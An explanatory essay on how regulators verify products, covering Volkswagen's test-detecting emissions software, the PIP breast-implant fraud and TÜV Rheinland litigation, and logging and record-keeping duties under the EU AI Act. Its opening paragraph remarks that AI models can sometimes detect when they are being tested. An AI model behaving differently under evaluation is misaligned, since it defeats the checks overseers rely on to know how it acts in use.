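The laboratory's figures were accurate, but Volkswagen had written software that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect official tests. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

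The cars had their own monitoring system, on-board diagnostics, which checks the parts that affect emissions, stores a fault code when one malfunctions and switches on a warning light. The West Virginia engineers checked all three cars for fault codes before driving them and found none. The catalysts and filters were working as the software directed, so there was no malfunction to detect. Volkswagen controlled the software that ran both the engine and the diagnostics.

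Volkswagen at first blamed the road measurements on technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 American cars to update their software. Californian officials tested the updated cars in 2015 and still found too much nitrogen oxide. They then changed the laboratory cycle so that it no longer matched the official test, and emissions rose in the laboratory too. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA said it would not approve the 2016 models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software that detected the official test.

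Road data gave the regulators a reason to investigate, but they needed controlled tests and a confession to establish the cause. The data were persuasive because the engineers owned the instruments and had no stake in the result. Europe already required checks on cars in use, but manufacturers did most of them and used the same laboratory cycle as the original test, so a car that detected the cycle when new would still detect it at 60,000 kilometres.

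The EU changed both the test and who runs it. Real-driving emissions tests, which the Commission had been preparing since 2011, became binding for new types of car in September 2017. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for about an hour and a half with a portable analyser on board. Varying traffic and speed make the test much harder for software to detect. The first version allowed a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre to emit 168 on the road. Later versions narrowed the gap, and authorities and independent laboratories now also test cars up to five years old.

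Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, made it compulsory for member states to check cars already sold. Each state must run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there, so a country with 2.8 million registrations must run at least 70. If a country runs more than five tests, a fifth of them must concern emissions. The Commission can also test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle.

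The newest rules, Euro 7, return to on-board monitoring and apply to new types of car and van from 29 November 2026. The vehicle must estimate or measure its own exhaust emissions while driving, detect when they exceed the limits, warn the driver, and be able to send data off the vehicle. The old diagnostics checked for broken parts, but this monitoring could in principle also detect excess emissions when software had turned down a working catalyst. The manufacturer still supplies the sensors and software, so Euro 7 keeps the road tests and bans devices that manipulate the monitoring.

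Fuel meters in cars are an example of what authorities can learn from such data. Most new cars in the EU have stored their lifetime fuel use and distance since 2021. The first large set of readings, which the Commission published in 2024, showed that petrol cars used about 24% more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official carbon dioxide figures, largely because owners charged them less than the test assumed. A high reading from one car does not make it non-compliant, since the owner may often tow a caravan. But thousands of readings together showed that the official test did not accurately reflect how people use plug-in hybrids, and the EU has since changed the calculation.

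### Medical devices and the renewal of certificates

The medical-device rules connect records from use to a conformity decision more directly than any of the others. Regulation (EU) 2017/745 requires each manufacturer to carry out post-market surveillance, which means actively and systematically gathering and analysing data on its devices for as long as they are in use. The data include complaints, serious incidents, feedback from doctors and patients, studies in the medical literature and information about similar devices. For many devices, the manufacturer must also run a clinical follow-up, for example by tracking patients through a registry.

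For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer summarises the results in a periodic safety update report. The manufacturer must update it at least once a year for the two highest risk classes and at least every two years for the class below. The report covers the balance of benefit and risk, the main findings of the clinical follow-up, sales volume, and an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often.

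Those sales and user figures make it possible to calculate complaint rates. Suppose the maker of an insulin pump receives 60 complaints about blocked tubes in one year and 90 in the next, while the number of pumps in use rises from 80,000 to 120,000. The rate is 7.5 complaints per 10,000 pumps in both years, even though the number of complaints rose by half. A log of failures without a count of successful uses can make a product look more or less safe than it is.

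For implants and other devices in the highest class, the notified body must review each report and add its own evaluation, which the authorities can read. For other devices, the manufacturer makes the report available to the notified body, which audits the company at least once a year. Manufacturers report serious incidents directly to the authorities, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

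A certificate lasts at most five years. To renew it, the manufacturer must give the notified body a summary of every change to the device, together with what it has learned from post-market surveillance, risk management and clinical follow-up. The notified body then reassesses the device and can refuse to renew the certificate. Experience with the device in hospitals thus becomes part of the evidence for the next certificate.

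Records from use can't replace the clinical evidence a manufacturer needs before it sells a medical device. For implants and other devices in the highest class, getting that evidence generally means running a clinical investigation with patients.

The notified body also usually sees only a summary of the data. An insulin pump may log every dose and alarm. If 4,000 pumps recorded an interrupted dose last year but only 90 users complained, a report based on complaints would contain 90 cases. The surveillance plan, which the manufacturer writes, largely determines whether anyone downloads the other records. An assessor would do well to ask which logs the manufacturer left out and why.

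In December 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the fixed five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews of devices by notified bodies. This would save manufacturers a lot of paperwork, but it would also remove the deadline by which someone must review the whole record again or let the certificate lapse. Even with that deadline, notified bodies have sometimes reviewed manufacturers' records poorly.

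## What went wrong when medical-device assessors relied on manufacturers' records?

For most of the 2000s, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with a silicone gel it had not declared to its assessors. TÜV Rheinland, the German inspection company that acted as its notified body, audited PIP about once a year and kept renewing its certificates. PIP's purchasing records were genuine and could have exposed the fraud, and the auditors had visited the department that kept them.

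### How PIP hid the gel

PIP's technical file named a medical-grade gel from an American supplier, NuSil, but PIP made its own gel from silicones meant for industrial use. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that NuSil's gel cost about €35 a litre and PIP's about €5. A criminal investigation dated the fraud from October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. Mas spoke of hiding ingredients as early as the 1990s.

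Gen Re, a reinsurer, estimates that there are more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide. About 30,000 of the women lived in France, where the health ministry advised them in December 2011 to have the implants removed as a precaution. The implants could rupture early, and the gel irritated tissue, though the authorities found no proven link with cancer. PIP used the undeclared gel in only part of its production, so a woman often could not tell which gel she had.

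PIP hired TÜV Rheinland in 1997 to assess its quality system for design, production and final inspection. When the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine the design file. The combined procedure is broadly what EU product law now calls module H1. TÜV approved the design on 15 March 2004 based on a file that named NuSil's gel, but PIP bought no NuSil gel that year.

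TÜV says its auditors visited PIP thirteen times, on average every eleven and a half months, though not in 2005. They announced their visits in advance, and employees hid the unapproved gel until the auditors had left, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions only during tests. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), a statement by the company, adds that PIP gave auditors extensive paperwork, including a design file, batch files and manufacturing instructions, all of which described the declared gel.

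PIP also removed its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database, but it did not falsify the entries for NuSil, and these revealed the deception. The Cour de cassation recounts that NuSil purchases fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain NuSil's gel, as many as in the previous three years combined.

Assuming an average implant holds 300 grams of gel, though sizes vary, 20,000 implants need about six tonnes. An auditor could have seen the problem without opening an implant by comparing the purchase ledger with the production figures. The auditor could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

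The French medical-device agency, then called AFSSAPS, inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Inspectors noticed discarded containers of industrial silicone outside a production building and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the file. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. In December 2013 a Marseille court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud and fined him €75,000. The criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as one of PIP's victims.

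### When must an assessor look further?

Many of the women sued TÜV anyway, partly because PIP was insolvent and its policy with the insurer Allianz covered only harm that occurred in France. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that this limit did not indirectly discriminate by nationality (Neumann, *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*).

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong gel if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of a notified body. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court held that, under the device rules of the time, a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine devices or read the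 manufacturer's business records. But if it faced evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations. The court held that national law governed when a body that failed to do so had to compensate patients.

This rule is hard to apply to a case like PIP's, because the evidence that should make a notified body suspicious may be in business records that it has no general duty to read.

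In Germany, the Bundesgerichtshof, the country's highest civil court, dismissed Schmitt's appeal in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017) because the lower court had found nothing that should have alerted TÜV. In *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a health insurer sought to recover the cost of removing its members' implants. The Bundesgerichtshof held that patients had no rights under the contract between PIP and TÜV, but it left open a tort claim for culpably breaking rules meant to protect patients and sent the case back to Nuremberg.

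TÜV's auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. They had also checked PIP's purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. The French appeal court in Aix-en-Provence concluded that the missing gel was an obvious anomaly and should have led to an unannounced visit, which would have uncovered the fraud. The Cour de cassation upheld this reasoning in May 2023.

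TÜV argued that it had audited by sampling, which is normal practice. To match gel to implants at every audit, it would have had to pick out one NuSil gel among eight that PIP bought, separate the silicone implants from other products, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It said this made sense only if the auditors already had suspicions about the gel.

The objection has some force for 2002 and 2003, when PIP was still buying some NuSil gel and auditors would have had to work to establish a shortfall. It is weak for 2004, because the auditors who came that November needed only to notice that PIP had bought no NuSil gel, its main ingredient, all year, and to ask where the stock was.

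*Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a Cour de cassation ruling from the same day in a case from Paris, lists other warnings, all serious and recurring problems that the auditors themselves had written down. PIP's sterilisation process was inadequate, as was its system for monitoring incidents and handling complaints. PIP set up a complaints database in February 2006, but the auditors could not check it. TÜV replied that PIP had corrected the deviations. The Paris appeal court thought that TÜV should still have noticed them accumulating, even if they were closed one by one.

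Most of the auditors came from TÜV Rheinland France, a company in the same group as the German notified body. The Paris court found that the auditors had played down the deviations they recorded and had recommended keeping the certificate. TÜV Rheinland France had also grown steadily closer to PIP, and it managed the commercial relationship between PIP and the notified body, including the notified body's fee.

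The French litigation changed direction several times:

| Date | Court | Result for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix appeal court | Not liable |
| October 2018 | Highest civil court | 2015 judgment overturned, case sent to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix appeal court, in later cases | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable from September 2006 |
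| May 2023 | Highest civil court | Liability upheld, remaining issues sent to Lyon |

TÜV paid the women €5.8 million under the first judgment, but the 2015 ruling required them to return it, according to *Prothèses PIP*, an article in Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. In the later Aix cases, the judges accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety. They rejected claims from 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the model TÜV had certified, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

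The main issue for the Lyon court was when TÜV's liability began. The Aix court had dated it from April 2001, but said the fraud started later. The Paris court had dated it from September 2006, although it accepted that the purchase records were suspicious well before then. The highest court found that each court had contradicted itself. TÜV has pointed out that the Lyon court's judgments can also be appealed.

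German and French courts applied the same European rule but reached different results, probably partly because the French judges could draw on the criminal investigation, with its purchase figures and interviews with auditors. The French courts also required more of the assessor. In France, a notified body that has opened a set of records can be liable for an obvious anomaly in them, whether or not it noticed.

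### A fake hip and a fruit net

PIP deceived its notified body. Journalists wanted to know what would happen if a manufacturer was fairly open about a bad product.

In 2012 reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as representatives of a fictitious Chinese company that wanted approval for a fictitious artificial hip. They modelled their paperwork on metal-on-metal hips of a kind that manufacturers had withdrawn because they shed metal debris into patients. Notified bodies in the Czech Republic and Slovakia were willing to help get the hip onto the European market. A representative of one notified body told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

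Two years later Jet Schouten, a reporter for the Dutch television programme Radar, presented a net for packing mandarin oranges as a surgical mesh for women with pelvic organ prolapse, a condition in which the womb or bladder drops out of place. She submitted a technical file for it to three notified bodies, and none raised a fundamental objection.

Neither product received a certificate. A notified body could fairly answer that the detailed review had not yet happened and that salespeople are always encouraging at the start. The tests are therefore better evidence of how these bodies treated customers than of what they would finally have approved. The hip investigators also chose bodies that looked likely to be lenient, so their findings can't show how common the attitude was. Even so, a manufacturer needs only one lenient body, because a certificate from any body is valid across the EU.

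The mandarin net led to a much larger project. In November 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the Implant Files, which some 250 journalists from 59 media outlets had worked on (Wery, *Scandale des implants*, 2018). They analysed a decade of reports to the FDA and counted more than 1.7 million injuries and nearly 83,000 deaths that the reports linked to medical devices. The FDA warns that such a report does not prove that the device caused the harm.

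The journalists relied on American data because the United States publishes its incident reports. Europe collected similar reports, but the public could not search them. Surgeons, manufacturers and national authorities each held part of the record, and no one could compare failure rates across Europe.

### What the EU changed

The Commission acted on PIP well before the courts had finished. In September 2013 it issued Recommendation 2013/473/EU, which advised notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, and more often if the devices were high-risk. At least two auditors should spend at least a day there and check a recently made device against the technical file. If they needed a visa to reach a factory abroad, the manufacturer should give them a signed invitation in advance with the date left blank.

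It also told notified bodies to check whether the quantity of key raw materials a manufacturer bought or made matched the number of finished products. TÜV had not made this comparison at PIP.

A binding regulation issued the same month changed how authorities supervise the notified bodies. Until then, each member state had designated and monitored its own, so one lax authority could put patients in every member state at risk. The regulation introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine a notified body together with its national authority. They visit its offices, review files it has approved and check whether its staff are qualified for the devices they assess.

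Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices made most of this permanent:

- The notified body must carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years and must keep its plan for these visits secret from the manufacturer.
- During the visit it must test samples from production, or have them tested. It can also take devices from the market.
- For devices in the highest class, the surveillance must include a test of essential materials and, where appropriate, a comparison of the quantities bought with the number of devices made.
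- A lead auditor should generally not lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

Five years is a long time between visits when a fraud like PIP's ran for more than seven. But the manufacturer no longer knows when the visit will come, so it would have to keep the drums hidden all the time.

These reforms reduced the number of notified bodies for medical devices, which was about 80 in 2012. Some then failed the new assessments or gave up, others merged, and the British ones dropped out after Brexit. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, authorities had designated only about 20 under it. By 2025 there were around 50.

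The remaining notified bodies had more work to do on each file, and every manufacturer needed a new certificate. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. Nearly 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Hospitals feared losing devices that had worked well for years, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Prescrire, an independent French medical journal, had reason to warn that notified bodies' stronger powers would take years to have an effect.

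In December 2025 the Commission proposed ending the fixed five-year limit on certificates, partly in response to this bottleneck. The proposal would also make routine audits less frequent and reserve unannounced visits for when there is a specific cause for concern. Parliament and the Council must agree before it becomes law.

The bottleneck is real, but the change to unannounced visits looks like a mistake. It would move the law back towards the rule in Schmitt, under which an assessor looks further only once it has a reason to. PIP's auditors had a reason in November 2004 but did not recognise it. Unannounced visits made regardless of suspicion do not depend on auditors recognising such a reason.

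### Which of these failures would better logs have prevented?

Better logs would have helped most with the false records. PIP deleted purchases from its database, and a tamper-evident log would have revealed the deletions. An auditor who saw that someone kept removing silicone purchases would have had clear grounds for an unannounced visit.

But Mas could have kept the industrial silicone out of the database by paying for it through another company. Automatic logs from the filling machines would have shown the time, the batch number and 300 grams dispensed, but they would not have exposed him unless a sensor could tell one gel from the other. The provider of a CV screener could similarly replace version 4.2.1 with a cheaper model and leave the label unchanged. Every later log entry would then carry the wrong version number, even though no one had altered the log.

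The NuSil purchase records were accurate, PIP had not tampered with them, and the auditors had access to the department that held them. TÜV missed the fraud because nobody compared them with the production figures. A better log would not have helped, but a rule requiring that comparison might have ended the fraud in 2004.

The comparison works because PIP needed the NuSil entries for its own accounts, and because NuSil kept its own shipping records, which PIP could not alter. An assessor of a CV screener could similarly compare the number of applications in an employer's recruitment system with the number of scores in the provider's log. If the employer received 52,000 applications in a year and the log contains 47,000 scores, the assessor would need an explanation for the other 5,000. There may be an innocent reason, such as applicants who withdrew early.

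Complaint records would have given little early warning. According to an official French report that TÜV cited, the cumulative rupture rate of PIP's implants stayed around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and rose only at the end of 2009. Implants take years to fail, and surgeons do not report every rupture. TÜV also said the rules did not entitle it to receive these incident reports. An assessor with full access to them would probably have learned of the problem before 2010, but several years after the purchase ledger could have revealed it.

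Logs do little to reduce assessors' commercial dependence on manufacturers. TÜV's auditors recorded problems with sterilisation and complaints but played them down, and they could have played down more evidence of the same kind. The reforms try to limit this dependence by rotating auditors and supervising notified bodies more closely, but manufacturers still choose their notified body and pay its fees.

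Even an honest assessor also has to know what a record should look like. The Paris appeal court noted that PIP's auditors did not have the design file with them, and thought this might explain why they did not know how PIP was supposed to use the NuSil gel. TÜV answered that auditors of a quality system do not need the design file. That may be right for checking whether staff follow procedures, but an auditor who does not know which materials the design specifies can't notice that one is missing. Similarly, an assessor checking a log of 100,000 CV scores can confirm little more than that the entries exist and are neatly formatted, unless they know what cut-off the provider tested and which version it approved.

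## What must a high-risk AI system log, and who keeps and sees the logs?

PIP's accounts had to show what the company bought, and they contained evidence of the missing gel. The AI Act's rule on logs, Article 12, is much less specific. For most high-risk systems, it states what the log is for and lets the provider decide what to record.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 requires a logging function but does not expressly oblige anyone to leave it switched on, though other articles mostly make up for this omission. The provider must, where relevant, explain in the instructions for use how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, and deployers must follow the instructions. The system must be able to write log entries throughout its lifetime, but nobody has to keep the entries that long.

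In the text of Article 12 that the European Commission publishes, logging must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's post-market monitoring
- the deployer's own monitoring of the system while using it

The three logging purposes in Article 12 all concern what happens after sale, and none of them is to demonstrate conformity. Under the Machinery Regulation, by contrast, logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity. Article 12 does not prevent an authority from using a log as evidence of conformity, but a provider that designs its log for troubleshooting may leave out information an assessor would want.

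Article 12 lists actual fields only for remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance without their active involvement, for instance by comparing faces in a railway station with a watchlist. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Normally two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. An invented entry with these fields might look like this:

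```
use_start     2028-06-02 07:00:00
use_end       2028-06-02 11:00:00
database      missing_persons_v112
match_input   frame_5520193.jpg
verified_by   officer_2207, officer_3141
```

An authority could learn from this entry who approved the match and which image they saw, but not how many missing people walked past unrecognised, because the log has to contain input data only for matches. That limit is reasonable, since a log of every face would amount to a database of everyone who used the station. Article 12 does not expressly require the version number in the database field, but without it an investigator might not know who was on the watchlist that morning.

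### What the provider can decide for itself

For every other high-risk system, the provider decides which events to log, in how much detail and in what format. One CV screener might log every score, cut-off and human check. Another might log only errors, version changes and a daily total, such as "1,204 CVs scored, 311 shortlisted, 0 errors". The total would be somewhat useful for monitoring, but it wouldn't show what happened to a particular applicant.

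Article 12 limits the provider's freedom by requiring a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A market surveillance authority could reasonably object that daily totals are not appropriate for a system that helps decide who gets a job. But the authority could rely only on that general phrase, and the provider could reply that its log serves all three purposes well enough.

Makers of automated cars must provide a standard way to read the recorded data. Article 12 contains no such rule, so an authority that inspects ten CV-screening systems may have to interpret ten differently organised logs.

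### How the draft standards fill the gap

Two draft standards would narrow these choices. prEN 18229-1 comes from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations that the Commission asked to support the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems generally. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, attributes the division of work between them to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which the international body usually leads on the technical work and CEN builds on it. The European draft ties that technical work to the AI Act and lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents whose content forms part of its own requirements, so a provider will need both.

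The contents list of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, outlines how a provider would choose which events to log. The provider first identifies what could go wrong, using prEN 18228, a separate draft standard on risk management. It then determines how much traceability those risks require, chooses events under several headings, and keeps reassessing the choice. Other clauses cover storage and retention, protection of the log, privacy, and what to write in the technical documentation and the instructions for use.

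Suppose the CV screener tends to mark down gaps in employment. In the draft's terms, that tendency is a hazard, and it becomes a hazardous situation when the system scores real applicants who took parental leave. The harm is discrimination, since CEN counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, along with injury. The table below uses slightly shortened headings from the draft and invented examples.

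| Heading in the draft | What the CV screener might log |
|---|---|
| Events supporting analysis of hazardous situations | The score and cut-off for each CV, and whether the CV has a career gap |
| Events indicating potential substantial modifications | A new model version, or use for a type of job the provider never tested |
| Events for post-market monitoring | The share of applicants shortlisted each month |
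| Events for supporting the deployer in monitoring | Recruiters' overrides, and rejections that no recruiter checked |

The draft's definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not occur. If recruiters are supposed to review every rejection, a rejection without a review is an event, and a complete log would record it.

A table in the draft links the amount of traceability to the kind of harm. The first question in the table is whether the harm from any identified hazardous situation is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it to its source, which could take years for some systems.

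The draft also explains what traceability means under Article 12. The logs should let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of how the system functioned to verify that it operated in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This explanation brings the logs much closer to conformity evidence than the three purposes in Article 12 do. But it is in a note to a definition, and notes in standards do not create requirements. The committee may still change the note.

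The weakness of this method is that the log misses whatever the risk analysis missed. A provider that never thought about career gaps has no reason to log them, and may learn about the problem only from a complaint. The draft's clause on reassessing events helps, but adding a new field does not fill in earlier entries. The international draft, published as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), acknowledges in its introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This makes conformity assessment harder, because the provider must finish it before then.

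The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 gives more engineering detail and sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups. Ordinary operation includes user requests, software errors and unusual inputs. Automated monitoring includes signs of bias, attacks and model drift (a gradual change in how well a model performs). Human oversight covers interventions by people. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineers' association, lists some of the information the draft requires: error codes, severity, any retries or fallback, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

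An annex to ISO/IEC 24970 contains an example information model for structuring the data. Providers can adapt or ignore it, because the annex is only informative and, as VDE explains, the standard imposes no fixed schema. That makes sense for an international standard that has to suit both chatbots and robots, but it is a missed opportunity for European authorities. prEN 18229-1 would be the natural place to set a common format for at least the basic fields.

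Neither document is finished as a European standard. On 28 May 2026, CEN submitted prEN 18229-1 to enquiry, the stage when national standards bodies comment on a draft. This step was originally due in February 2025, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. ISO/IEC 24970 is further along and had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute, lists the European version as a final draft, and CEN plans to publish it in June 2027.

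### The one cited standard does not cover logging

A provider can already follow one finished standard, EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the AI Act and part of a broader suite.

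The citation of EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption of conformity for logging, because the standard is about how a company organises its work. The contents list of a late draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has headings on documented information, changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring and serious incidents, but none on logging. A provider that follows the standard will probably have a procedure for deciding what to log and a manager responsible for it, but its log could still consist of daily totals.

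It is also a little uncertain how much the citation helps the provider show compliance on quality management itself. The European Commission's request to the standards organisations described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which include logging, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden onto public authorities to disprove conformity. Until the Commission cites a logging standard, the provider has to justify its own choice of events to log. It seems sensible for the provider to follow the draft standards voluntarily and explain why in the technical documentation, but an authority could still disagree without having to rebut a presumption.

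EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to citation. If CEN publishes the logging standard on schedule and the Commission is equally quick, the citation will come around the end of August 2027, only three months before Article 12 starts to apply to providers of CV screeners. Given the delays so far, many providers will probably have to design their logs without a cited standard.

Outsiders also cannot easily see who is making these choices. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes a civil society organisation's complaint that the standards bodies need not disclose who works on the AI standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had failed to ensure a balanced representation of interests. In its reply, which the European Ombudsman published,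 the Commission described manufacturers that rely on cited standards as automatically deemed compliant, which is a good reason to know who writes those standards.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not binding. Parliament and the Council must still agree to the Commission's October proposal to reform standard-setting, so the committee will probably finish the logging standard under the present rules.

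### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate automatically, as far as those logs are under their control. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records financial-services law already requires.

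Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management records and the declaration of conformity available to authorities for ten years after it puts the system on the market. The technical documentation includes the test logs, so a provider must keep the scores from its 10,000 test applications for that long, though it can often delete the scores of real applicants after six months.

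It is reasonable to treat runtime logs and test logs differently, because a popular screening system may score millions of people a year, and those people's data deserve more protection than old test files. But the runtime log may be the only record of what happened in use, since the test log describes what the provider expected to happen.

The phrase "under their control" means that contracts and software design determine who keeps the logs. The provider will normally hold the log if the screener runs on the provider's servers, and the employer will if it installs the screener on its own computers. A provider that does not want to hold embarrassing entries can design the product so that only its customers store them, although this would make its post-market monitoring harder.

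Articles 19 and 26(6) may not cover some relevant records. For example, a recruiter might overrule a score in the employer's personnel software, which is not part of the AI system. The AI system did not generate that entry, so neither article requires anyone to keep it.

Another gap is that Article 19 does not provide for logs to remain available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes. Article 18 requires member states to arrange this for the provider's documentation. After an insolvency like PIP's, the runtime records could disappear along with the company's servers.

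### When the complaint arrives after the logs have gone

Suppose the applicant in the invented log entry, whom the screener scored at 0.41 on 14 March 2028, lives in France and had been on parental leave for two years. In February 2029 a former employee of Example Logistics tells her that the screener gave lower scores to applicants with career gaps, and she complains. French law gives her five years to claim compensation, counted from when the discrimination came to light, so she is well within time.

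By then the entry may no longer exist. If the employer and the provider both keep logs for exactly six months, they will have deleted it on 14 September 2028, five months before she had a reason to ask for it.

The provider still has the technical documentation, which it must keep until January 2038. If the test logs show that version 4.2.1 gave lower scores to CVs with career gaps, that helps her a lot. She probably has a copy of her CV, so an expert could reproduce her score if the provider has archived the model. But Article 18 lists documents and does not clearly oblige the provider to archive the model itself.

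Nobody could recover the rest of the entry in this way. The employer may have set the 0.55 cut-off itself, and the technical documentation would show only the default. The field showing that no recruiter reviewed the rejection is lost. The other applicants' scores are also lost, and they might have shown that people with similar experience but no career gap were accepted at this stage.

Under EU discrimination law, a claimant must establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to give any information at all may count as one of those facts. An employer that deleted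 its log on schedule could argue that it no longer had the information and so had not refused to give it.

Her best argument would be that six months was too short. Six months is only the minimum, and the retention period has to be appropriate to the system's purpose. Where applicants have five years to sue, deleting logs after six months is hard to defend for a system that helps decide who gets a job. The rule in prEN 18229-1 on irreversible harm would also support her argument, if losing a job opportunity counts as irreversible. Winning this argument would not restore the deleted entry, but a court might be more willing to draw conclusions from its absence.

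The outcome depends a lot on national law. In Germany a rejected applicant normally has two months from the rejection to make a claim in writing, so the log would usually still exist. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people who need their data for a legal claim can require a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. The French applicant could have used this right until September 2028, if she had suspected anything by then.

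### What authorities can obtain

Article 21 requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs the provider controls when the authority makes a reasoned request. A provider that replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum for failing to keep the logs is higher, at €15 million or 3%. In both cases the maximum is the larger of the two amounts, or the smaller for small companies.

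Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where they need it for their work. They can also see the source code if they need it to assess conformity and tests and audits based on the other material have proved insufficient. This list does not include runtime logs.

Article 21 applies only to providers, so an authority needs another power to obtain logs held by a deployer. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation lets authorities demand relevant documents and data from businesses in the supply chain, and the AI Act extends this to deployers. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. These powers are probably enough, but giving providers and deployers the same duty would have been simpler, particularly as deployers will often hold the only copy of the logs.

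An authority also has to act before the logs are deleted. If someone complains five months after a decision, officials have about a month to work out which logs exist and who has them. Article 19 does not expressly pause deletion when a complaint comes in. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later inquiries into the cause, but this rule does not mention the system's old logs.

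People affected by a system's decisions have weaker rights under the AI Act. They can complain to the market surveillance authority. For most uses listed in Annex III, anyone significantly affected by a decision can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer can give that explanation in a letter without showing the applicant the log. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation kept under the Act if they need it for their work.

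### What injured people can obtain in court

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, strengthens the position of some claimants. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault.

Suppose the doors of a new lift close on a passenger in 2029 and break her wrist. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, including the log of the door-safety software. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the log in a form that is easy to understand. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the lift was defective.

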